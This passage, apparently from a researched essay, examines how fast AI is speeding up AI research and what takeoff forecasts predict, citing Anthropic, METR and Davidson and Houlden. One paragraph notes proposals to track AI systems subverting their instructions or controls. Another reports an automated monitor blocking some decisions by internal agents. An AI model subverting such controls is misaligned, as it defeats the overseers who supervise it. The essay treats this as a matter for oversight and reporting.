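GDP may miss some of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots, and the total was far more than AI companies earn. The newsletter Import AI reports on a paper in which economists estimate that the American "AI economy" is growing by 2,000% a year and try to explain why the official figures barely show it. These findings matter for people's welfare, but less for the feedback loop, because benefits that users get for free don't provide money for chips.

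### Running out of GDP

AI investment has grown much faster than the economy. As Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out, exponential growth in inputs soon becomes impossible to sustain, although investment showed no sign of slowing in 2025. In forthcoming work, Basil Halperin, one of the four economists behind the network model, calls this problem "running out of GDP", because productivity might not grow fast enough to support ever larger spending on AI research.

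If the five companies spend about $760 billion in 2026, they will spend the equivalent of 2.5% of a $30 trillion American economy. If their spending kept doubling every year, it would exceed today's entire American output in 2032. Money from other countries would delay that limit by only a year or two. Long before then, AI would be competing with housing, health care and the rest of the economy for workers and materials.

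Shortages of chip components and opposition to data centres could become obstacles sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Halperin's argument is compatible with the model he wrote with Davidson, Houlden and Korinek. In that model, compute grows because output grows, whereas today it grows mainly because AI is taking a larger share of output. That share cannot rise indefinitely, so the rapid growth of compute in recent years is not evidence that the economic loop can sustain itself.

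If the share stopped rising before AI had sped up the economy, compute would grow only as fast as output and chip performance per dollar combined. With output growing by 3% a year and performance per dollar by 32%, compute would grow by about 36% a year. The stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, but it would eventually take more than two years to double. This slowdown would be avoided only if AI sped up the growth of output or of performance per dollar within the next few years.

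## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies publish impressive figures about the work AI does for them, but the figures measure at least four different things:

- the share of a company's code that AI writes
- the time AI saves on a task
- research output, or how many useful improvements the company finds in a given time
- the pace of capability growth, or how fast new models improve

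AI can speed up individual tasks a great deal while barely changing how fast AI capability grows. Suppose a team spends 30% of its time writing code, and AI takes over 80% of that work. If AI does its share instantly and nobody has to check it, a 100-hour project takes 76 hours, so the team works 1.32 times as fast. But labour is only one input to research. Ho and Whitfill give it a weight of one third, so research output rises by about 10%. If better software accounts for half of capability growth and larger training runs for the rest, capability grows about 5% faster. The table compares this case with one in which all staff work four times as fast.

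| Measure | AI writes 80% of the code | Staff work four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the staff | 1.32x | 4x |
| Research output | 1.10x | 1.59x |
| Pace of capability growth | 1.05x | 1.29x |

The weights are guesses, and the calculation assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other (σ = 1). With a lower σ, the gains in the last two rows would be smaller.

### How much code does AI write?

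Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google say their staff use AI in nearly all technical work. This describes how widely staff use AI rather than how much time it saves them.

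The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. People also produce more low-value code when code takes less effort to write. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed in an October 2025 post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

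In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes made its service more reliable but did not save four years of research time.

AI-written code also has to be good enough to use. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. People still have to review much of it, which Anthropic says has become a bottleneck. In a 2026 study cited by Chan and colleagues, Whitfill, Wu and others found that many AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, would not be accepted into the real project.

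### Can people tell how much time AI saves them?

The best-known experiment is a randomised trial that Joel Becker and three colleagues at METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

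The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its main result is out of date. The result is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up, which make up most of the newer evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a May 2026 METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude extra work they took on because AI made it easy. However, respondents had to imagine working without AI, and some had not done so for months. One employee told Anthropic they had not written any code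 themselves for about five months.

Partly because of METR's findings about self-reports, Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. It still believes that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times as fast as they could without AI. This is plausible for tasks that are mostly programming, but nobody has published a randomised trial that tests it with current models inside an AI company.

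### Is AI producing research results?

AI does best at research when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Real training runs would not become 52 times as fast, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves.

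In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

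Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which choice was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best evidence for acceleration, but Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is therefore more informative than the 64% figure.

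AI also still fails at work that experienced researchers can do. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which take people hours or days. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review, but only for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Other researchers have found that experts rate AI's research ideas highly, but that AI has weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

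Anthropic now tries to measure AI's overall role in its research with its R&D Automation Index, which it described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The index grades work on a scale by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no people involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

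Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic calculates the index from Slack messages and other work records. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that an AI system might misjudge work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Like the share of code, the index can rise because AI does many additional tasks of modest value.

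According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could now be anywhere from a fraction of a per cent to most of the total. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds its agents much more useful than before, since it could have used the same chips for experiments. But compute is an input, and the figure does not measure how many discoveries the agents made.

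### Has AI progress become faster?

If AI were greatly accelerating research, new models should be improving faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising faster around April 2024, but AI's help with research is an unlikely cause, because Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code until early 2025. The trend has shown no visible change since then, even though AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic. Epoch AI measured a rise of about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025, and 14 points a year since September 2024 in data up to September 2026.

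This is good evidence against a large acceleration, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. In the earlier table, a true fourfold gain in staff speed made capability grow only 29% faster, which would raise 14 points a year to 18. After six months, the difference would be two points, which is easy to miss. Improvements in research also take months to appear in released models. Since ideas get harder to find, progress might also have slowed without AI's help.

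*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about Mythos Preview, argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. But one model doesn't establish a trend, and a larger training run could produce the same jump without any faster research. Todd raises this possibility about a jump in results on agentic tasks in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). He concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot. He also suggests watching the price of compute, which should rise if better algorithms make each chip more valuable faster than factories can supply new ones. He thinks it might be rising already.

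Anthropic similarly said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The newest evidence comes from an outside review of Anthropic by METR. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, examined internal evidence on the pace of the company's research. According to AP (2026), Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

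This does not contradict the August report, because Anthropic compared its work with what its staff could do without AI, while a comparison with the previous year also includes the effects of more staff and more chips. If r is 1, tripling research effort every year only keeps software improving at the same pace, so doubling the pace would require something more. That could be AI's help or unusually fast growth in Anthropic's spending.

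Outsiders can't settle this from the published assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it.

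Estimates also differ on how much more productive staff would have to be for overall progress to double. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the gain it had observed, or roughly 40x if that gain was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if every researcher worked about five times as fast.

Most of this disagreement could come from how much weight labour is given in research. If software accounts for half of capability growth and the other half stays the same, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Staff would then have to work 27 times as fast if labour's weight is one third (3³), or nine times as fast if it is one half (3²). Anthropic's 40x corresponds to a weight of about 0.3, and Redwood Research's 5x to about 0.7. So even a perfect measurement of staff productivity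 would leave a wide range of possible rates of AI progress.

### Can the loop sustain itself yet?

Progress can be faster because of AI without the loop being strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues have made a first estimate of how far the software loop is from that threshold. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software growth) > 1

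They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. For the third quantity they use 6.5, the slope of models' ECI scores plotted against the natural logarithm of training compute. This assumes that better software raises capability as much as an equal increase in compute does. For the loop to sustain itself, the second quantity then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. One ECI point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

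At a slope of 6.5, a year's threefold improvement in software adds about seven ECI points. Companies currently have to triple their research effort to achieve that improvement. If models that were seven points better tripled research effort by themselves, progress could continue at the same pace without more people or chips. If they more than tripled it, progress would accelerate.

To estimate the effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI saved engineers any time. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, each point multiplies productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. Seven points would then increase research effort about 1.8-fold, well short of threefold. Multiplying the three quantities gives a loop strength of about 0.56, where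 1 is the threshold.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models | 1.06 |
| r is 0.45, the low end of Tadepalli's range | 0.25 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, the top of METR's survey range | 0.28 |
| Labour has a weight of one third in research effort | 0.19 |
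| All of the fourfold gain came from the last eight ECI points | 1.13 |

The estimate of 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on a self-reported gain that Anthropic thinks is overstated, and it treats faster work by staff as if it increased all research effort. The r of 1.89 is also too high here, because it ignores growth in experimental compute.

The data are also mismatched, because Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain for Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is that of Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview's lead were 12 points, the gain would be about 12% per point, and if it were 20 points, about 7%.

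The slope of 6.5 could be too high, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and have better software. Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models, in which software stays the same, corresponds to a slope of roughly 3.7 on the ECI scale. A lower slope would by itself weaken the loop, but it would also mean that compute explains less of past progress and software explains more, so r would have to be higher.

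To combine the two effects, suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold. At a slope of 6.5, software contributes about four of the 14 points, and the loop's strength is 0.3. At a slope of 3.7, software contributes more than eight points, and the strength is 0.7. Both strengths are below 1, but they depend on the growth of training compute, for which there is little data after 2024.

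The last row of the table is the most serious challenge to the estimate. An average over 16 points could obscure a recent rise, and acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The fast rise in Anthropic's automation index supports this, but the index does not measure productivity.

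Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effect without surveys. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI research agents shows how much they contribute. The gain in research effort per ECI point is this share multiplied by γ, a measure of how many extra agents one point is worth. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 from older research on training and inference compute.

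Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, spending the whole budget would barely be enough. OpenAI's 100-fold increase matters because it affects this share, but OpenAI's announcement did not give the share. The estimate of γ is also weak, since it combines two studies that used different tasks and older models.

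METR researchers who worked on the calibration call it "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress its most uncertain part. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains are below the threshold but likely approaching it. They cite this calibration, so their statement is not independent evidence.

### What AI companies could publish

Most of these uncertainties concern facts that AI companies know or could find out. The next table lists some of the data that Cunningham and colleagues ask for.

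| Data | What it would help to estimate | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How much progress comes from software | Little |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | r, and how much AI researchers contribute | Some estimates for staff and experiments, none for AI researchers |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's research output | Individual examples |
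| Effect of a better model on research productivity | Growth in research effort per ECI point | Mostly surveys |

The best evidence for the last row would come from a randomised trial in which a company gave some researchers its newest model and others an older one. Few trials could distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% one, so the two models would need to be more than one point apart. If they were seven points apart, the same rates per point would compound to gains of about 1.8x and 2.7x. The trial would also have to measure finished research rather than code or hours.

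In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose indicators that companies could track continuously. One is capital's share of research spending, which should rise if companies replace researchers with AI running on chips. Another is how researchers spend their time. If they write less code but spend the saved hours checking AI's work, output may hardly change. The paper also proposes tracking incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or controls, because the automation that speeds up research could also make it harder to oversee. Another aim is to find out whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

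Anthropic has started to publish figures of this kind. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% among AI-led work. These figures help show how Anthropic supervises its agents, but they don't measure the strength of the feedback loop.

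Public evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) calls "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A company can therefore choose which figures to release and change its definitions between reports. Chan and colleagues say current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which indicators companies must report. They propose standard reports to governments and independent auditors. Auditors could then examine commercially sensitive figures without passing them to competitors, but the public might still have to accept the conclusions without seeing most of the evidence, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

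## How fast a takeoff do the forecasting models predict?

Forecasts of takeoff speed combine uncertain estimates of how fast compute and software improve, how much AI adds to research, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Published forecasts range from a few months to more than ten years. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the inputs, and some comes from measuring takeoff from different starting points. The best-known older model starts when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, whereas most later ones start when AI takes over AI research.

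### From 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it will take to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. It divides the increase in effective compute needed to train the more capable AI by the rate at which the effective compute in the largest training run grows.

Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. He bases this on weak evidence. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which gives a factor of about 100,000. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller factor. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five more IQ points, and Davidson, "extrapolating heroically",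 estimates that a brain ten times as large would add 120 points. Making a model ten times as large takes perhaps 100 times the training compute.

The comparison with brains treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI may be far better at some tasks than others. It could then do the easiest 20% long before the rest, which would make the distance larger. The distance would be smaller if automating only part of a job is so awkward that companies wait until AI can do nearly all of it.

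Davidson estimates that if people did all the research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year and crossing the gap would take 8 years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives 12 years, which help from AI cuts to 5 years. Most of this help comes late in the takeoff, because research goes 2 to 8 times as fast when AI does half of the tasks and 4 to 64 times as fast when it does three quarters, depending on the amount of AI labour.

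Davidson then ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median takeoff time fell to about three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. If so, the automation of AI research will already be well advanced when AI can automate 20% of tasks overall. He also used his judgement to adjust the results for sudden jumps in capability and for delays in training and deploying models, which the simulation leaves out.

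| Chance that takeoff is at least this fast | Simulation | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The distance is the most important assumption. It can't exceed the distance from today's AI to AI that can do everything, so anyone who thinks AI that can do everything is fairly easy to reach should also expect a fast takeoff. Developers could cross a short distance mainly by giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. Davidson guessed that this share could triple every year until it reached a cap.

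A slower takeoff can bring full automation sooner. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson holds the difficulty of full automation fixed and finds that making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years. With a short takeoff, AI becomes useful to researchers only shortly before full automation, so it has less time to help them. He also expects about three years between the two capability milestones, but about ten years between people actually using AI for 20% of economic tasks and using it for more than 95%.

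### Which of the 2023 inputs are out of date?

Several of the model's inputs now look too slow:

| Input | Davidson's assumption in 2023 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | Doubles every 2.5 years, or 2.2 once investment surges | Doubles every eight months or faster |
| Worldwide spending on AI chips | Doubles every three years after the surge | Grew almost 1.9-fold a year from 2024 |
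| Performance per dollar of chips | Doubles every three years at first | Doubles every two and a half years |

He deliberately chose the slow figure for software, and noted that a faster one would speed up takeoff and bring full automation forward by two to five years. The model also had investment rising too late. Its investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, worth roughly $3 trillion a year. The largest American technology companies were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year when AI companies earned only a small fraction of that $3 trillion.

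The median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043. Many people who follow AI research closely now take much earlier dates seriously, at least for the automation of AI research. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) gave a chance of just under 30% that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from its author's earlier estimate of about 15%. It describes these guesses as unstable.

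Newer inputs imply a faster takeoff. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years without help from AI, half as long as in the 2023 estimate. If AI's help still shortened the time by the original model's factor of 2.5, takeoff would last about 1.6 years.

That figure holds only if compute keeps growing. If software accounts for half of the tenfold growth and training compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow only about threefold a year, and the crossing would again take eight years without AI's help. It would probably take longer, since researchers would also have less compute for experiments than the trend implies. The newer data therefore make a fast takeoff more likely, but it still depends on investment, which can't keep growing much faster than the economy for long.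 The data also don't reduce the uncertainty about the size of the gap.

### Three years of progress in one?

Davidson and Houlden start the clock later, when AI can do all AI research, and hold the stock of chips fixed. To make "full automation" definite, they suppose that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour then rises 900-fold. From there they use Jones's equation, with labour and experimental compute as partial substitutes (σ = 1). The result depends on four inputs:

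| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| r, on a fixed stock of chips | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the gain from extra parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input is λ multiplied by the weight of labour in research. When this input is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 23% faster. The median for r comes from a long series of adjustments, which raise a historical estimate of 1.4 to 4 and then lower it to 1.2.

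They compare several rough estimates of the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers estimated that this workforce would speed up overall progress by 2x to 20x, with an average of 5x. Since software has supplied only about half of past progress, a 5x rise in the overall pace from software alone means a 10x rise in software progress. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as having fewer bugs or running smaller experiments, their estimates came to 28x for software. The growth equation gives 15x. The median of 8x is lower than all three software estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation. That is a sensible reason to lower the estimate, but the size of the reduction is a guess.

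Davidson and Houlden then drew values for the four inputs at random, many times over:

| Years of AI progress | Chance of fitting them into one year | Chance of fitting them into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 or more | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress at the recent pace, roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, means a thousandfold increase in effective compute. In the model, this increase has to come from software, without any extra chips, so six years of software progress at the usual rate must happen in one year.

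These probabilities apply only after full automation. They also assume nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, to understand how they work or to deal with legal risks. A company that stopped for three months between generations could not make much progress in four months.

Almost all of the speed-up comes from the initial jump in the amount of research labour, and the feedback loop adds little. With every input at its median, software progress starts at eight times its recent pace, peaks at a little over ten times after about five months, and is below six times by the end of the year because r falls with each improvement. I calculate from the equations that this adds up to a little over four years of AI progress, compared with four years if r had stayed at exactly 1.

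Ten years of progress can happen in one only if the feedback loop itself contributes to the acceleration. For that, software must start far from its limits, and r must stay well above 1 until software is close to those limits. Davidson and Houlden find this plausible but unlikely. They rule out thirty years of progress in one year unless AI discovers an entirely new approach, because that much progress would require a further 10^30-fold gain in efficiency.

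They also tested two changes to the model. In one, developers spend part of each gain on shortening training runs, so that training keeps pace with research. In a typical explosion in the model, software has to double about five times before research runs twice as fast. This change raises the number to six, but moves the probabilities by only a point or two. In the other, AI's help builds up gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years in one rises to 32%, so the forecast of ten years in one is much less stable. It rises because the gradual version starts from an earlier date, when software is further from its limits and r is higher.

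One reader complained online that Davidson and Houlden's paper does too little to stress how crude its estimates are, and that 40 pages with a growth model and a simulation make them look more reliable than they are. Davidson and Houlden do describe the work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and tell readers to trust at most one significant figure. But the complaint is partly justified, because random sampling can only reproduce the uncertainty that they put in.

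### How far is software from its limits?

The least certain of the four inputs is how much better software could get. Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a halfway mark. They estimate that a person's brain does about 10^24 FLOP from birth to adulthood. If the first AI that can automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Allowing for error, they put the factor between 100 and a million.

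They then ask how much better than a person a learner could be, and list possible gains:

- **More data for its size:** the brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. By the rules that apply to language models, it is far too large for so little data, and correcting this could save a factor of 10 to 100,000.
- **More relevant and better data:** an expert in machine learning spends only part of life studying machine learning, and much of the teaching is poor. Together these might be worth a factor of 10 to 3,000.
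- **Better learning algorithms:** brain cells signal slowly and adjust their connections using only local information, which computers need not do. Evolution also missed some good designs. These might add a factor of 10 to 3,000.
- **Smaller gains:** combining the best of human variation, and letting copies share thoughts directly instead of through language, might each add a factor of 3 to 10.

Multiplying these gives a factor between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper bound to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. They then include the gap between AI and human learning, which brings the range to between 10^6 and 10^16, or 6 to 16 years of progress at tenfold a year.

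The list is good evidence that human learning is not the limit, but it is much weaker as a measurement. Nobody knows whether the rule about data and model size holds for brains, and that item alone can account for five of the sixteen factors of ten. Nobody has seen software gains on this scale either. The largest recorded gain that Davidson and Houlden found was a hundredfold in three years, for training a model to the level of GPT-2.

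The predicted takeoff speed also depends on how r falls as software approaches its limit. In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. It might instead fall quickly and early, if most of the remaining gains needed huge experiments, or stay high until software was within a factor of ten of the limit. The historical record doesn't show which path is right, because nobody has yet taken a technology of this kind to its limit.

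### A large speed-up without an explosion

Even a loop that fades out can begin with a burst of progress. The next table shows how many years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, software alone would produce in the first year after full automation. It uses the same equations, with p at 0.3 and r held constant.

| Initial speed-up of software progress | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
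| 2x | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 8x | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 20x | 1.8 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 32x | 2.1 | 3.6 | 16 |

With a speed-up of 20x and r = 0.7, software progress slows from the first day, and by the end of the year it is down to 2.4 times its old pace. The year still brings three years of progress, half of it in the first three months. If compute also kept growing at its current rate, it would add about half a year, for a total of about 3.5 years.

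So showing that r is below 1 rules out a self-sustaining acceleration, but AI could still change more in one year than it did in the previous three. To rule that out, a sceptic also has to argue that the initial speed-up would be small. The obvious argument is that a shortage of experimental compute would limit it.

More crowding (a lower p) means that a growing workforce helps less, but with r fixed at 0.7, it also means that the difficulty of improving software rises more slowly. The second effect is larger in this case, which gives three years of progress with p at 0.3 and two with p at 0.6. If AI's help arrives gradually, some of these gains will come before full automation, which would spread the burst over a longer period.

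### Milestones instead of growth equations

The *Takeoff Forecast* largely avoids estimating r. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote it in 2025 to support *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project. They set out milestones in AI's ability to do AI research. For each step between milestones, they estimate how long people without AI's help would take to make the software improvements needed. They also estimate how much AI speeds up research at each milestone, and have the speed-up rise from one milestone's value to the next's during each step.

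Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step would take people four years without AI, and that AI makes research 5 times as fast at the start of the step and 25 times as fast at the end. If the speed-up rises by the same percentage with each unit of work completed, the step takes about five months.

The forecast predicts that software progress will speed up 5x at the "superhuman coder" milestone, when AI matches the best human programmers but lags behind in research judgement. It predicts a 417x speed-up at the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, when AI matches the best human researchers in everything. According to Davidson and Houlden, the forecast explicitly accounts for a shortage of compute and still predicts large gains from smaller, better-designed experiments and less wasted computing.

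The 417x is hard to reconcile with even a mild limit from compute, because the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 with equal weights is only 32x. Someone who accepts 417x must believe that σ is higher, that compute carries much less weight, or that the formula doesn't apply to researchers who know which experiments to run.

Another problem is that the model can account for ideas getting harder to find only through the estimates of how long people would need to reach each milestone. If forecasters make the later steps too short, they get an explosion almost automatically, because every milestone brings a higher speed-up. The method has an advantage over growth equations because it is based on recognisable abilities instead of an abstract quantity of software. But people have no experience of how long it would take them to build a superhuman researcher, so the key durations rest on judgement.

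Davidson and Houlden place AI 2027's forecast towards the fast end of their own range. By a rough calculation, their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario. The two forecasts partly describe different stages, because AI 2027's superhuman researcher is more capable than the AI systems at the start of Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

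In the simplest calculation, Chan and colleagues find that software progress becomes ten times faster within about 18 months if r stays at its historical level and nothing else holds research back. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, as it does today, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, the pace is more than ten times its starting level, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

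The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out any jump in the pace of research at the moment of automation. If research began at eight times today's pace, a further tenfold acceleration would take about two months.

In another respect it is very generous. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if newcomers made their colleagues more productive. Most economists assume the opposite, and so do Davidson and Houlden, who use a λ of 0.6 and then halve it because labour is only part of research. This difference matters more than the difference in r:

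| Assumptions, held constant throughout | r | Time until software improves ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | 1.5 years |
| The same r, with p = 0.3 | 1.4 | 6 years |
| Davidson and Houlden's medians, without an initial jump or a limit | 1.2 | 10 years |

The starting pace is the same in all three rows. Separate estimates of λ and β are less reliable than estimates of their ratio, so the 1.5 years is best read as how fast the loop could run under favourable conditions.

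### What do forecasters expect by 2029?

The probabilities for what happens after full automation all leave out the chance that full automation happens soon. In METR's 2025 forecasting pilot, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8%.

These forecasts are much lower than the 57% chance of three years of progress in one, but the 57% assumes full automation. To compare them, we can multiply the 57% by the chance that full automation happens in time. Redwood Research's figure of just under 30% by the end of 2028 gives about 17%, close to the experts' answer. The earlier figure of 15% gives about 9%, close to the superforecasters'. The match is partly luck, since progress could triple without full automation, and an explosion that began late in 2028 might not be visible in time. Still,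 the calculation shows that people can agree about what happens after automation and differ by a factor of two about the next few years.

Chan and colleagues note that if the recent trend in METR's time horizon continues, AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They call the extrapolation tentative. Even then, research would not be fully automated, because someone would still have to choose the projects and judge the results.

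### Which inputs cause the disagreements?

Each row of the last table changes one input, or a closely linked pair, and shows how far the answer moves.

| Disagreement | Input behind it | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| How long it takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Growth of effective compute: threefold or tenfold a year | Without AI's help, a 10,000-fold gap takes 8 years or 4 |
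| The same | Size of the gap: 100-fold or 10,000-fold | At tenfold a year, without AI's help, it takes 2 years or 4 |
| Whether a fading loop still brings a burst of progress | Initial speed-up: 2x or 20x, with r = 0.7 | The first year brings 0.8 or 3 years of progress |
| How quickly a self-sustaining loop accelerates | Gain from extra researchers: an exponent of 0.3 or 1.4, with r = 1.4 | Progress becomes ten times as fast in 6 years or 1.5 |
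| Whether ten years of progress could fit into one | Starting point: r of 1.2 and 11 years from the limits, or r of 1.7 and 14 years | The chance is 18% or 32% |
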